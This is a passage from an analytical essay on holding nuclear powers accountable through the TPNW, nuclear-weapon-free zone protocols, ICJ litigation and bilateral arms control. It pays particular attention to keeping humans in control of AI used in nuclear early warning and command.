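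Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that the conference adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus. In the declaration, the parties warned that nuclear weapons could become more dangerous if armed forces use AI and other new technologies for early warning, command and communications, and they urged the nuclear powers to keep humans in control. By mentioning early warning, they addressed more than the final decision to launch, much as the General Assembly had done in resolution 80/23. They also said that ending reliance on nuclear weapons in military doctrines "is imperative", which makes it harder to read their call for human control as approval of a launch ordered by a human.

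Similar wording had failed at the NPT conference seven months earlier. Sethi and Samudra (2026) report that the Non-Aligned Movement, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea were among those that had backed some version of it. Russia called the reference unnecessary, and it disappeared from the text. This supports Tariq Rauf's account that Russia was the objector. None of the states that had to agree at the ban treaty's conference had a nuclear command system, so consensus was easy and required no changes from them. For the same reason, no government that would have to change its procedures has accepted the demand or must report on it.

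The parties can at least keep studying the subject. They made their 15-member Scientific Advisory Group permanent, according to *TPNW First Review Conference 2026*, a blog analysis by Perera (2026). Independent scientists could compare what the nuclear powers publish about AI from year to year, but the treaty gives them no access to those countries' systems. The parties are next due to meet in late November 2028, with Indonesia as chair.

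### Aid to people harmed by nuclear tests

Nuclear powers have carried out more than 2,000 test explosions, many far from their own capitals, on land where other peoples lived. Helping the victims is a form of accountability for past harm.

Article 6 of the TPNW requires each party to provide medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support to victims under its own jurisdiction, and to take steps to clean up contaminated land. Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons, and Kiribati, where Britain and the United States did, have therefore accepted duties for damage that other states caused. A practical reason for this is that the affected state runs the hospitals and controls the land. Article 7 gives affected parties a right to seek help, and other parties must provide it if they can.

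Article 7 also gives any party that has used or tested nuclear weapons a responsibility to help affected parties. None of the eight states known to have tested them has joined the treaty, so this responsibility currently applies to no state. Affected states keep any claims they have under other law, because Article 6 does not reduce other states' duties.

The 2026 conference tried to fill part of the gap with a UN-run programme that will match affected communities with offers of financial help from governments, private groups and others. Melissa Parke, who heads ICAN, quotes the decision's description of the mechanism as "voluntary" in *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (2026). The parties postponed an international trust fund, which would have given the work a steadier source of money, but pledged to keep working towards it. Perera reports that a special committee will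 take up the question.

A matching programme could get a clinic built sooner than a lawsuit would. But it is closer to charity than to accountability as Grant and Keohane define it, because a donor that had no part in the tests may pay while the country that carried them out does nothing. The programme's records could still serve as evidence, since they would show in one place what affected communities say they need and which governments have offered nothing.

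Parke told reporters that the conference had nevertheless influenced two nuclear powers. Britain had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests the week before, and France had widened its law on compensation for test victims that same week. Parke said both countries knew this was a key issue for the conference.

The timing is weak evidence that the conference influenced either country. The British inquiry opened before the conference began, so at most Britain acted in anticipation of it. British veterans, who vote in British elections, had also been pressing their government for decades. France's original compensation law dates from 2010, seven years before the ban treaty. A French parliamentary inquiry into the tests in Polynesia recommended changes to the law in June 2025, almost a year and a half before the National Assembly's vote, which Perera dates to 1 December 2026.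 The conference cannot have prompted a reform already under way, although it could have affected the date of the vote.

Better evidence would be a minister citing the conference, or documents showing that a government changed its timetable because of it. It is easier to believe the more modest claim that survivors and campaigners have kept raising the subject for years and that the ban treaty has given them a regular platform. Even then, both governments acted through their own institutions and on their own terms, and an inquiry into British veterans does not address the concerns of the islanders of Kiribati.

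### Promises not to attack the zones

In a nuclear-weapon-free zone, the countries of a region agree to keep nuclear weapons out of their territory. There are five such zones, and Mongolia has a similar status on its own. Together they cover 120 of the world's 195 widely recognised countries, according to *The Geography of Nuclear Restraint in a Fragmenting Order* (Samuel, Pirnavskaia and Hesse, 2026), a study funded by the British government.

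The members want commitments from the nuclear powers in return but cannot impose them, so they attach protocols to the zone treaties. These are short additional agreements that outsiders can ratify. In the most important one, a nuclear power promises to respect the zone and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members. In another, countries that control territories inside the zone promise to keep those territories free of nuclear weapons too. The table's figures for three of the five zones come from Samuel and colleagues.

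| Zone | States that have ratified the treaty | Ratified the promise not to attack | Signed but not ratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 of 33 signatories | All five nuclear-weapon states | None |
| South Pacific | 14 of 14 | Russia, China, France, United Kingdom | United States |
| Africa | 43 of 53 | Russia, China, France, United Kingdom | United States |

The United States has signed but not ratified the protocols for the Central Asian, African and South Pacific zones. None of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states had signed the Southeast Asian protocol by 2025, partly because the zone covers wide areas of sea that their ships and submarines use. Samuel and colleagues cite the American position in the South Pacific as a sign that support for a zone can stay partial even where ratifying would require little sacrifice. The zones' protocols are addressed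 to the five, so India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have made no promises under them.

Even a ratified promise may have conditions. The Latin American treaty and its protocol forbid reservations, so governments attached "declarations" instead, which can have much the same effect. The United States and Britain said they would be free to reconsider their promises if a member committed aggression with the support of a nuclear power. The Soviet Union made a similar statement, and France reserved its right of self-defence. These conditions are understandable, but each nuclear power would decide for itself whether they had been met, probably in the middle of a war.

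Geography also causes disputes. The African zone's map includes the Chagos Islands, where Britain and the United States have a large military base on Diego Garcia. Officials told Samuel and colleagues that the African commission responsible for the treaty still has no clear procedure for raising such disputes with outside powers.

The protocols are nonetheless among the few legally binding promises that nuclear powers have made to non-nuclear states about using the weapons. They limit who may be a target but don't cover how a launch decision is made. If faulty warning software started a war between Russia and the United States, the effects on climate and food could harm Brazil without either country having broken its promise to Latin America.

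### How Latin America checks its own members

The Latin American treaty, known as the Treaty of Tlatelolco after the district of Mexico City where governments signed it in 1967, also has a detailed procedure for dealing with suspicions. The agency that runs it, OPANAL, consists of a conference of all members, a council of five elected states and a small secretariat. The text reprinted by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies sets out these steps:

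1. Every six months, each member reports to OPANAL and the IAEA that no forbidden activity has taken place on its territory. The reports stay confidential unless the member agrees to release them.
2. If another member is worried about an unusual event, it can ask for more information. With the council's approval, OPANAL's secretary general puts the question and explains the reasons for it. The member has promised to cooperate "promptly and fully", and all members are told about the question and the answer.
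3. If doubts remain, the council can ask the IAEA to carry out a special inspection. All members receive the results.
4. If the conference concludes that a member is not complying, it tells that member and makes recommendations.
5. If the violation might endanger peace, the conference reports it to the UN Security Council, the General Assembly, the Organization of American States and the IAEA.

This procedure has all four parts of accountability. The consequence is the weakest part, because OPANAL cannot punish anyone itself and the Security Council may not act. But officials told Samuel and colleagues that members can raise concerns at regular meetings, and quickly in an emergency, which helps keep suspicions from turning into mistrust. Argentina and Brazil, once nuclear rivals, also have a joint agency through which they inspect each other's nuclear material.

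Members accepted these intrusions partly because each could check the others and none had an arsenal to protect. Under the treaty, only full members "shall be affected" by OPANAL's decisions, and a nuclear power that ratifies only a protocol does not become a full member. Chile can start the procedure at the second step if it has doubts about the reactor Brazil is building for a submarine, but it cannot use the procedure for doubts about the software in an American warning centre, even though the United States has ratified both protocols.

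Members that disagree about the treaty's meaning may take their dispute to the International Court of Justice, but only if both sides consent.

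## Taking nuclear powers to court

Only states can bring cases to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, and in almost every case the state being sued must have accepted its jurisdiction. A state can do this for a single dispute, by joining a treaty that sends disputes to the Court, or by making a standing declaration that covers future disputes with any other state that has made one. Most declarations include exceptions. The NPT has no clause sending disputes to the Court, so a non-nuclear state that wants a ruling on Article VI has to rely on these declarations. A judgment binds both sides, but if the loser ignores it, the winner can only appeal to the Security Council, where each of the five nuclear-weapon states has a veto.

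The Court can also give advisory opinions, which are not binding and don't require any state's consent. The General Assembly and the Security Council may ask it any legal question. Other authorised UN bodies may ask only about their own work. In 1996 the judges refused to answer the World Health Organization's question about nuclear weapons because the legality of using them fell outside the organization's work on health. On the same day they answered a broader question from the General Assembly.

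### The 1996 opinion

The Assembly had asked whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. More than 500 organisations had campaigned for the request, according to Peace and Health Blog's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion* (2026). Some governments urged the Court not to answer, arguing that the question was too abstract and that a reply might harm disarmament talks. The judges voted 13 to 1 to comply with the request. The table shows their main findings, from the UN's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996).

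| Finding | Vote |
|---|---|
| No rule specifically authorises the threat or use of nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
| No rule bans it completely | 11 to 3 |
| Any threat or use must comply with the UN Charter and the law of armed conflict | Unanimous |
| Threat or use would generally be illegal, but the Court cannot decide about extreme self-defence | 7 to 7, with the president's casting vote |
| States must pursue and conclude negotiations on nuclear disarmament | Unanimous |

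The finding of general illegality rests on humanitarian law, the rules that limit how armed forces fight. Armies may not cause soldiers unnecessary suffering. They also may not attack civilians, so they may not use weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from military targets. The judges held that these rules apply to all weapons, "those of the present and those of the future". No government had argued that nuclear weapons were exempt because they were newer than the rules. By the same reasoning, a military could not claim that AI is exempt because it is new.

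The judges thought the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with humanitarian law, but they lacked the facts to say that every use would violate it. Britain had argued that a small weapon used against warships at sea might kill few civilians. The Court also recognised each state's right to survival and left open whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons if its existence were at stake.

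The judges disagreed about what this gap meant. Gilbert Guillaume, from France, reasoned that states are free to act where the law has no rule, so the Court had implicitly accepted deterrence. The Court's president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, insisted that nobody should read the opinion that way. Stephen Schwebel, from the United States, would have preferred no opinion to one that left the most important question unanswered.

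Ten of the 14 judges accepted that using nuclear weapons would at least generally be illegal, even though the vote on the finding was tied. Three of the seven judges who voted against it did so because they considered the weapons illegal without exception, according to Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice on Nuclear Weapons* (2026).

The finding on disarmament went beyond what the Assembly had asked. Article VI commits the NPT's parties to pursue negotiations, but the judges said that the parties must also conclude them. Bedjaoui argued that this duty had also become customary law, which would extend it to the four nuclear powers outside the treaty.

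### The Marshall Islands cases

The Marshall Islands, a small Pacific country where the United States tested nuclear weapons from 1946 to 1958, tried to have the Court enforce this duty. On 24 April 2014 it filed an application against each of the nine nuclear powers. It argued that the duty to negotiate binds all nine, through the NPT or custom, and that none had met it. It asked for compliance, not money, and in the British case it wanted the Court to order the United Kingdom to comply within a year, if necessary by starting the negotiations.

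Of the nine nuclear-armed states that the Marshall Islands tried to sue at the International Court of Justice, only Britain, India and Pakistan had standing declarations accepting the Court's jurisdiction. The Marshall Islands invited the other six to accept it for these cases, and none did. The United States and Russia, which have more than four-fifths of the world's warheads, therefore never had to answer the claims in court.

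In *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016), the ICJ accepted the first of Britain's five objections, that no dispute had existed when the case began. The judges held that a dispute exists only if the accused state "was aware, or could not have been unaware" that the other side opposed its conduct. So the Court did not decide whether Britain had negotiated in good faith.

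The Marshall Islands relied mainly on two speeches. In September 2013 its foreign minister urged nuclear powers to "intensify efforts" towards disarmament, which the judges took as encouragement. In February 2014, at a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, its delegation said that states with nuclear arsenals were "failing to fulfil their legal obligations". The judges replied that Britain had not attended, that the conference was about the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, and that the speech did not specify what Britain had done wrong. They also held that a dispute must exist before a case is filed, because otherwise the accused government would have had no chance to respond first.

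The judges split 8 to 8 in the British case, and President Ronny Abraham's casting vote decided it. They dismissed the cases against India and Pakistan on the same ground by 9 votes to 7, as Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases* reports.

All five judges from the nuclear-weapon states voted for Britain, as did the Indian, Japanese and Italian judges. This pattern invites suspicion but does not prove bias. The Slovak and Australian judges, whose countries rely on American protection, voted against Britain. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 5 October 2016* (2016), Abraham said he felt bound by the awareness test, despite his past reservations, because earlier judgments had established it.

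The dissenters' best argument was that the Marshall Islands could easily have corrected the fault by sending Britain a letter setting out its complaint and filing the same case again. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Crawford* (2016), Crawford pointed out that in 2008 the Court had let Croatia sue Serbia although one condition was missing at the start, because making Croatia file again would have served no purpose. He also wrote that the Court had never before rejected an entire case for lack of a dispute, and that earlier judgments had mentioned awareness as a fact without requiring it.

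Crawford also argued that a dispute can form between groups of states at international meetings, without an exchange of letters between two governments. Non-nuclear states had for years accused the nuclear-weapon states of neglecting Article VI. India and Pakistan attended the Nayarit conference, yet the Court still found that they had not been aware of a dispute. It is fair to warn a government before suing it, but Britain is unlikely to have been surprised that the Marshall Islands, a country damaged by nuclear tests, thought it was disarming too slowly.

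A second attempt would now fail for a different reason, which is that Britain and Pakistan have since limited the Court's jurisdiction over them. In 2017 Britain changed its declaration to exclude disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four nuclear-weapon states also take part. Pakistan excluded matters of national security the same year. The United States had withdrawn its own declaration in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it. A nuclear power can narrow or withdraw its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, at least for future cases.

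The 2016 judgment suggests that a state planning a case about AI should first send the other government a written complaint that names the conduct and the rule it breaks. A General Assembly vote would not be enough. The judges warned that a state's vote on a resolution with many parts does not show its position on each part, though an explanation of the vote may help. Britain voted against the resolution on AI in nuclear command and complained that it neglected AI's benefits, but that is not the same as denying a legal duty to keep humans in control.

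### When a public promise becomes law

A government can also bind itself through its own public statements. In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France refused to appear. During 1974 French officials began saying that the tests would move underground. France said in a diplomatic note that the coming series would "in the normal course of events" be the last in the atmosphere. The president then said at a press conference that it would be the last, and in October the defence minister said there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975.

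Australia's attorney-general told the Senate that these statements gave the country no legal protection. The judges disagreed by 9 votes to 6. In the Australian case, the ICJ (1974) set out when a government's statement becomes a legal obligation:

- The government must make it publicly and intend to be bound by it.
- It may be spoken or written, and no other state has to accept it or give anything in return.
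- Judges should interpret it narrowly, because it limits the state's freedom.
- It binds the state only within its actual terms.

The Court added that France had not reserved a right to change its mind whenever it liked.

Australia and New Zealand gained a binding promise but not the ruling they had asked for. In the parallel judgment, the ICJ (1974) held that New Zealand's claim no longer had any object, so it never decided whether the tests had been legal. That may have spared the two countries a defeat. *Word Made Law*, a law journal comment on the judgments, suggests that a majority might have found no legal duty, or that an unfavourable ruling might have had no effect. In 1995 New Zealand returned to the Court because France was about to test underground in the same region. The Court dismissed its request because the 1974 judgment had covered only atmospheric tests.

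Among the promises of human control, India's is perhaps the most like the French statements, because its foreign secretary made it in one sentence of a public speech. If the American promise of 2022 was legally binding, the United States could not weaken it in 2026 just by leaving out a few words.

A court would probably find that these governments did not intend to bind themselves. France announced the end of a particular activity in response to a specific demand during a lawsuit, whereas the nuclear powers made most of their promises of human control in policy papers and reports. In 1986, ICJ judges declined to treat as binding a remark Mali's president had made to a news agency, because they saw no intention to create an obligation. Even if judges accepted India's sentence as law, they would interpret it narrowly, and a system in which a person gave the final order might satisfy it.

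A breach would also be much harder to detect than an atmospheric test, whose fallout other countries could measure. Still, a government that wants its promise to be binding could say so in one sentence. Non-nuclear states could ask each nuclear power whether it is willing to say this, and a refusal would suggest that it doesn't want to be bound.

### What a claim about AI would need

Suppose Mexico learned that a nuclear power had let software assess missile warnings and that its officers could no longer see the separate sensor readings. To win a case, Mexico would need a legal duty, a breach of it, evidence and a court with jurisdiction. It would have little trouble showing who was responsible. *Implications of International Law for Nuclear Command, Control and Communications* explains that a state answers for its armed forces and officials, and for contractors working under its direction.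 So a government could not avoid responsibility by blaming the software or the company that supplied it.

Humanitarian law is a clear source of duties. Most of them apply to attacks, and Mexico would want a ruling before one, but some apply earlier. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* discusses a state's responsibility for failing to ensure, while developing or buying an AI system, that the system complies with international law. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires its parties to review the legality of new weapons and methods of warfare. But Britain and France say that the rules it introduced apply only to conventional weapons, and the United States never ratified it. A government could also argue that a warning program is not a weapon.

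The right to life is a less promising basis for a claim. In 1996 the ICJ held that whether a killing in war is arbitrary depends on humanitarian law, so this claim raises the same difficulties. The UN's Human Rights Committee said in 2018 that the threat or use of nuclear weapons is incompatible with the right to life, but its interpretation is not binding. Mexico would also have to show that the nuclear power has a duty to respect the right to life of people in Mexico.

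The duty to prevent serious harm to other countries fits the problem best because it is about managing risk. A state must take reasonable care that activities under its control do not cause such harm, a standard lawyers call due diligence. *Handle with Care* (Coco and Dias, 2023) examines how duties of this kind apply when states use AI. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, wrote that the relevant risks include a low probability of disastrous harm. A false alarm that leads to a nuclear launch would be an example. But this duty developed mainly from disputes about pollution, and a nuclear power would argue that the law on the use of force governs its command system instead.

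Mexico would then have to show a breach before any launch had taken place. In 2007 the ICJ held that a state breaks its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide occurs. If judges applied the same reasoning here, there would be no breach until a launch. A state can, however, break a duty to follow a procedure without causing any harm. In 2010 the Court found that Uruguay had failed to inform Argentina properly before authorising pulp mills on a shared river, although Argentina had not proved that the mills polluted it. That duty came from a treaty between the two countries. No treaty requires a nuclear power to test its warning software or to tell other states about it. A rule requiring this would help Mexico more than any general principle.

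Most of the evidence would be secret, and the ICJ has no power to seize documents. When Britain sued Albania over mines that had damaged its warships, it refused to produce naval orders, citing secrecy. The judges did not hold the refusal against Britain in their 1949 judgment, but they accepted that a state may rely more on circumstantial evidence when the other side controls the place where the facts occurred. Mexico could use auditors' reports, contracts, testimony to legislatures and whistleblowers. It would find far more of these in the United States than in North Korea, so the most open governments would again be the easiest to accuse.

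Two of Britain's objections that the Court left undecided in 2016 would be weaker in a case about AI. Britain argued that the Court could not judge Britain without the other nuclear powers, and that a judgment would have no practical effect. Crawford accepted that no state can negotiate alone, but thought a state could still break the duty to negotiate through its own conduct. A government can maintain human control without other states' cooperation. For example, it could let its officers see the raw sensor readings whatever its rivals did, so an order to do so would have a practical effect.

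Mexico would still have no court to go to. Six of the nine nuclear powers do not accept the ICJ's jurisdiction in advance, and Britain and Pakistan have excluded the most relevant disputes. India, the ninth, has long excluded disputes connected with armed conflict and self-defence, and it could argue that this exclusion covers its command system. National courts are not an easy alternative. The Marshall Islands also sued the United States in an American court, but the court dismissed the case and the Marshall Islands lost its appeal in 2017.

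### Asking for a new advisory opinion

The General Assembly could get around the lack of jurisdiction by asking the Court for another advisory opinion. It requested the 1996 opinion by 78 votes to 43, with 38 abstentions. In 2025, 118 states supported the resolution on AI in nuclear command, though some might not want to involve the Court.

Supporters of new requests often mention the Court's 2025 opinion on climate change. The Assembly had asked what duties states have to protect the climate. The judges answered that states must protect it from greenhouse gas emissions and may be legally responsible if they do not, according to IISD's *UN Initiates Follow-up to ICJ Opinion on Climate Change*. ASIL's *The ICJ’s Opinion on Climate Change* notes that the judges heard from 111 participants and were unanimous on every point. A July 2026 event in The Hague, described in WFM-IGP's *Nuclear Weapons,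 Climate Change and other Critical Global Issues*, covered the climate opinion together with the 1996 opinion.

A Dutch court used this opinion in January 2026 to assess the Netherlands' climate policy, and Mexico's Supreme Court cited it a month later, according to Verfassungsblog (2026). In May the Assembly endorsed the opinion by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions, UN News' *General Assembly backs historic World Court climate crisis ruling* (2026) reports. The United States, Russia and Israel were among the eight against, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *General Assembly backs ICJ’s historic climate crisis ruling*. But Tabak (2026), in *What Impact for the ICJ’s Ambitious Climate Case*, finds that concrete changes in policy have been limited.

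Nuclear risk resembles climate change in that a few states cause much of the danger, but everyone is exposed to it. Judges could apply the same duty of prevention to both. But governments that publish their emissions keep their warning systems secret, and a national court willing to examine a climate target may refuse to examine a launch procedure. The judges in the climate case also didn't have to consider anything like deterrence, a policy many states had relied on for years and which the International Court of Justice felt unable to ignore in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons.

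A new opinion would not bind any nuclear power. Thirty years after the unanimous finding on disarmament, the nuclear-weapon states have not concluded the negotiations it called for. In the European Leadership Network's *Thirty years later, the ICJ’s advisory opinion on nuclear weapons still matters* (2026), Jana Baldus thinks it is now even harder to predict how the Court would rule on nuclear weapons. The humanitarian arguments have grown stronger since 1996, but so has reliance on deterrence. Baldus doubts that legal arguments alone will change that reliance.

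A weak answer could also leave non-nuclear states worse off. If the judges said that human control requires only a person to give the final order, every nuclear power could claim to comply. The judges might also hold that the duty of prevention does not cover military command systems. While the law is unsettled, non-nuclear states can at least argue for a stricter reading. Guillaume's interpretation of the 1996 opinion shows how readily a supporter of deterrence can find permission even where the court left a question undecided.

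The Assembly could reduce this danger by asking only what care a state must take to prevent a mistaken launch and what it must tell other states about the risk. The judges could answer without deciding whether using nuclear weapons is ever legal. The Assembly could also wait for the UN scientific panel's report in 2027, because the Court left its 1996 answer incomplete partly for lack of facts.

Even if the Court's opinion were disappointing, the proceedings might produce useful information. In the 1990s several nuclear powers sent the Court written arguments and defended them at public hearings. If they did so again, they would have to explain what they think the law requires of their command systems, and other governments could respond. They could also refuse to take part, as France did in 1974.

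The Nautilus Institute's *The Need for an International Law-Informed Code of Conduct* proposes that states clarify the law without going to court, by adopting a code that sets out the law and best practice for nuclear command systems. The code would be modelled on an existing one for ballistic missiles. This would avoid the risk of an unfavourable court opinion, but the nuclear powers would have to agree to the text.

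## Talks among the nuclear powers, or oversight open to all states

Nuclear powers have long shared information with each other that they keep from everyone else. For years, Russian and American officers counted the warheads on missiles at each other's bases, which no non-nuclear state has ever had the right to do. Russia argues that talks about AI in nuclear command should also take place mainly among nuclear-armed states. Many non-nuclear states want a forum where they can ask questions too.

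### What the United States and Russia told each other

Under New START, the United States and Russia sent each other a detailed list of their long-range missiles, launchers and bombers twice a year. They also notified each other when a weapon moved or changed status, and exchanged more than 25,000 notices in twelve years. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons.

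Inspections let the host prove how many warheads a missile carried without revealing their design. The visitors picked one missile, and the hosts removed its nose cone and covered what was inside. The visitors then counted the covered objects and compared the total with the declared number. If Russia had secretly put extra warheads on one missile in ten, ten random checks would have had about a 65% chance of finding at least one such missile (1 − 0.9^10).

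The two countries took questions to a joint commission in Geneva, which had to meet at least twice a year and whenever either side asked. Hartwell and Spilman found that both countries used it to raise doubts about how the other was carrying out the treaty. They also agreed there on which test flights to share data from, and could make small changes to the inspection rules. But the commission could not settle everything, and Russia complained for years that it could not confirm that the United States had converted 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 bombers so that they could no longer be used for nuclear weapons.

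Other states had no seat on the commission and could not send it questions.

The system broke down for reasons largely unrelated to missile counts. The two countries paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and the commission last met in October 2021. Russia then refused to let inspections resume and postponed a commission session planned for November 2022 in protest at American support for Ukraine. Russia suspended the treaty three months later.

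In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump declined, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Kimball points out that the treaty's expiry left the two largest arsenals without agreed limits for the first time since 1972. Putin's offer did not include inspections, so the United States would have had to rely on satellites, which can find launchers but cannot count the warheads on a missile.

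### Hotlines and launch notices

Other agreements cover the minutes in which a war might start by mistake, so they are more relevant to AI. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline for written messages between their leaders in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In a 1971 agreement, each promised to tell the other immediately if its warning system detected unidentified objects, or if there were signs of interference with that system, whenever this could create a risk of nuclear war. This could well cover an intruder tampering with AI in a warning centre. But the agreement requires each government to tell only the other, so states such as Mexico or Kenya might never hear of the incident.

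Since 1988 the two countries have also given each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. Russia said in 2023 that it would keep sending these notices even though it had suspended New START. In November 2024 it warned the United States shortly before firing a new type of missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

China and Russia have had a launch-notification agreement since 2009. India and Pakistan have had one since 2005, but it covers only ballistic missiles, not cruise missiles like the one India accidentally fired into Pakistan in 2022. China and the United States have hotlines but no comparable agreement on launches. Hotlines also work only if both sides are willing to use them, and China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

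A non-nuclear state can also set off a nuclear alarm. In January 1995, Russian radar crews thought a research rocket launched from Norway might be an American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's aides activated the case used to authorise a nuclear strike. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews.

A wider system for launch notices has existed since 2002. More than 140 states, including the United States, Russia, Britain, France and India, have joined a voluntary code under which they announce ballistic missile and space rocket launches in advance. Austria runs the contact point that distributes the notices. China, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have not joined.

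### Seventeen years of talks among the five

The five nuclear-weapon states have met regularly since 2009 in the P5 process, which has no treaty or formal mandate behind it. The five take turns as chair, act by consensus and publish very little.

Its most useful work is probably on doctrine. Officials ask each other when their governments might use nuclear weapons, to check that they have understood each other's published policies correctly. Hartwell and Spilman note that this was one of the few discussions to continue after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. If Chinese officials learn that they have misread an American document, everyone is a little safer, including people outside the talks.

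The five met again in New York in the week of 5 October 2026, without announcing it. The public knows about the meeting only because diplomats spoke anonymously to a magazine, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). France, the current chair, had said in April that it wanted the five to discuss reducing strategic risks, ending production of bomb material, the test-ban treaty and a future security framework. By November, none of the five had described the discussions.

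This secrecy also makes basic facts hard to establish. CNN reported in October that China had proposed mutual visits to nuclear weapons laboratories, but senior Chinese officials denied it. The United States accuses China of secretly setting off a nuclear explosion with a yield of ten tons in 2020, and the two governments have discussed the charge privately. The test-ban monitoring network was designed to detect explosions about a hundred times larger, so other states cannot easily judge whether the charge is true.

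### American and Chinese talks on AI

American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, six months before their presidents affirmed human control over nuclear use. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to a new round of talks on AI safety. The first session took place in September as part of trade consultations, according to the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officers who run warning systems may well not have attended.

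When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions of the agreement. The American version calls the subject "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese version calls it AI. Both describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on "risks and benefits", which could include nuclear command but does not have to.

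The incident channel could be valuable in a crisis. Before the visit, a group of American and Chinese security experts warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). A quick denial through the channel might prevent a disastrous mistake, provided the other side believed it.

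Much about the channel still seems undecided. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted in mid-November that neither government had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the agreement has no means of verification or enforcement and should be judged as a voluntary step to build confidence. The next exchange was due in November, but it is unclear whether it took place.

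China says it wants wider talks as well. Its foreign ministry said in September that the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI and that China would also keep talking to the United States, Xinhua reported. But China abstained when the General Assembly voted on AI in nuclear command.

### What each side wanted in 2026

At the NPT review conference, the United States called for multilateral talks on strategic stability, which usually means that no nuclear power has a reason to strike first. Britain and France joined the call in May. The United States argues that limits on two countries make less sense when China is adding warheads quickly, and that all five nuclear-weapon states have duties under Article VI.

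China refused the proposal. Its disarmament chief, Sun Xiaobo, called it an attempt by the country with the largest arsenal to shift its "special and primary responsibilities" onto others, Flatoff and Kimball report. Russia has slightly more warheads than the United States, but the US arsenal is still far larger than China's, with about 3,700 usable warheads compared with about 620. A freeze by both countries would keep China at this disadvantage, while an equal ceiling of 1,550 would let it more than double its forces.

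Russia proposed keeping the New START limits for a year while it and the United States worked on a new agreement, and China supported the proposal. Kimball thinks the American offer could lead to more inaction because it was so vague and talks among five such different nuclear forces would be so complicated. He proposes that all five countries freeze the number of their long-range launchers while the United States and Russia negotiate. This would still require overcoming China's objection to a freeze.

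The word "stability" has not helped the talks. Trump and Xi agreed in May to build a relationship of "strategic stability", but the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* interprets the phrase as referring as much to politics and economics as to the military balance. Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump and Xi Take a First Step Toward Better Relations*, China has long wanted something more specific, which is for the United States to accept that neither country can fully protect itself from the other's nuclear weapons.

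On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in the Chinese city of Shenzhen, the first summit of its kind. Their declaration has two sentences on nuclear weapons, which reaffirm that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The full text, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI and sets no date for the dialogue. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

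The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) observes that Xi, in a statement released before the meeting, did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will discuss arms control. This was a faint sign of movement, but Trump said that morning that China had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons. That would leave the United States with about 1,700 usable warheads, still almost three times as many as China has. Trump called the cut "a hard thing" to do.

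According to the newspaper Vedomosti, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the next day that the conditions for official disarmament talks did not yet exist, either with the United States alone or with China as well. The three countries could still hold their dialogue on risk, which commits them to less than disarmament talks would.

### The case for leaving it to the nuclear powers

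The argument for talks among the nuclear powers is that only they can take their own missiles off alert or change the software in their own warning centres, and they can trade such changes with each other. Russia could stand down missiles in exchange for an American change, but Brazil has none to stand down. The record gives this argument a lot of support. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and has about 12,200 today, and most of the reduction came from decisions in Washington and Moscow, some under treaties between the two and some as matching unilateral cuts.

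Small groups can also share more information, because nobody could expect 190 governments to be as discreet. Under New START, for example, the United States and Russia inspected each other's missiles, so both had a reason to protect what they learned.

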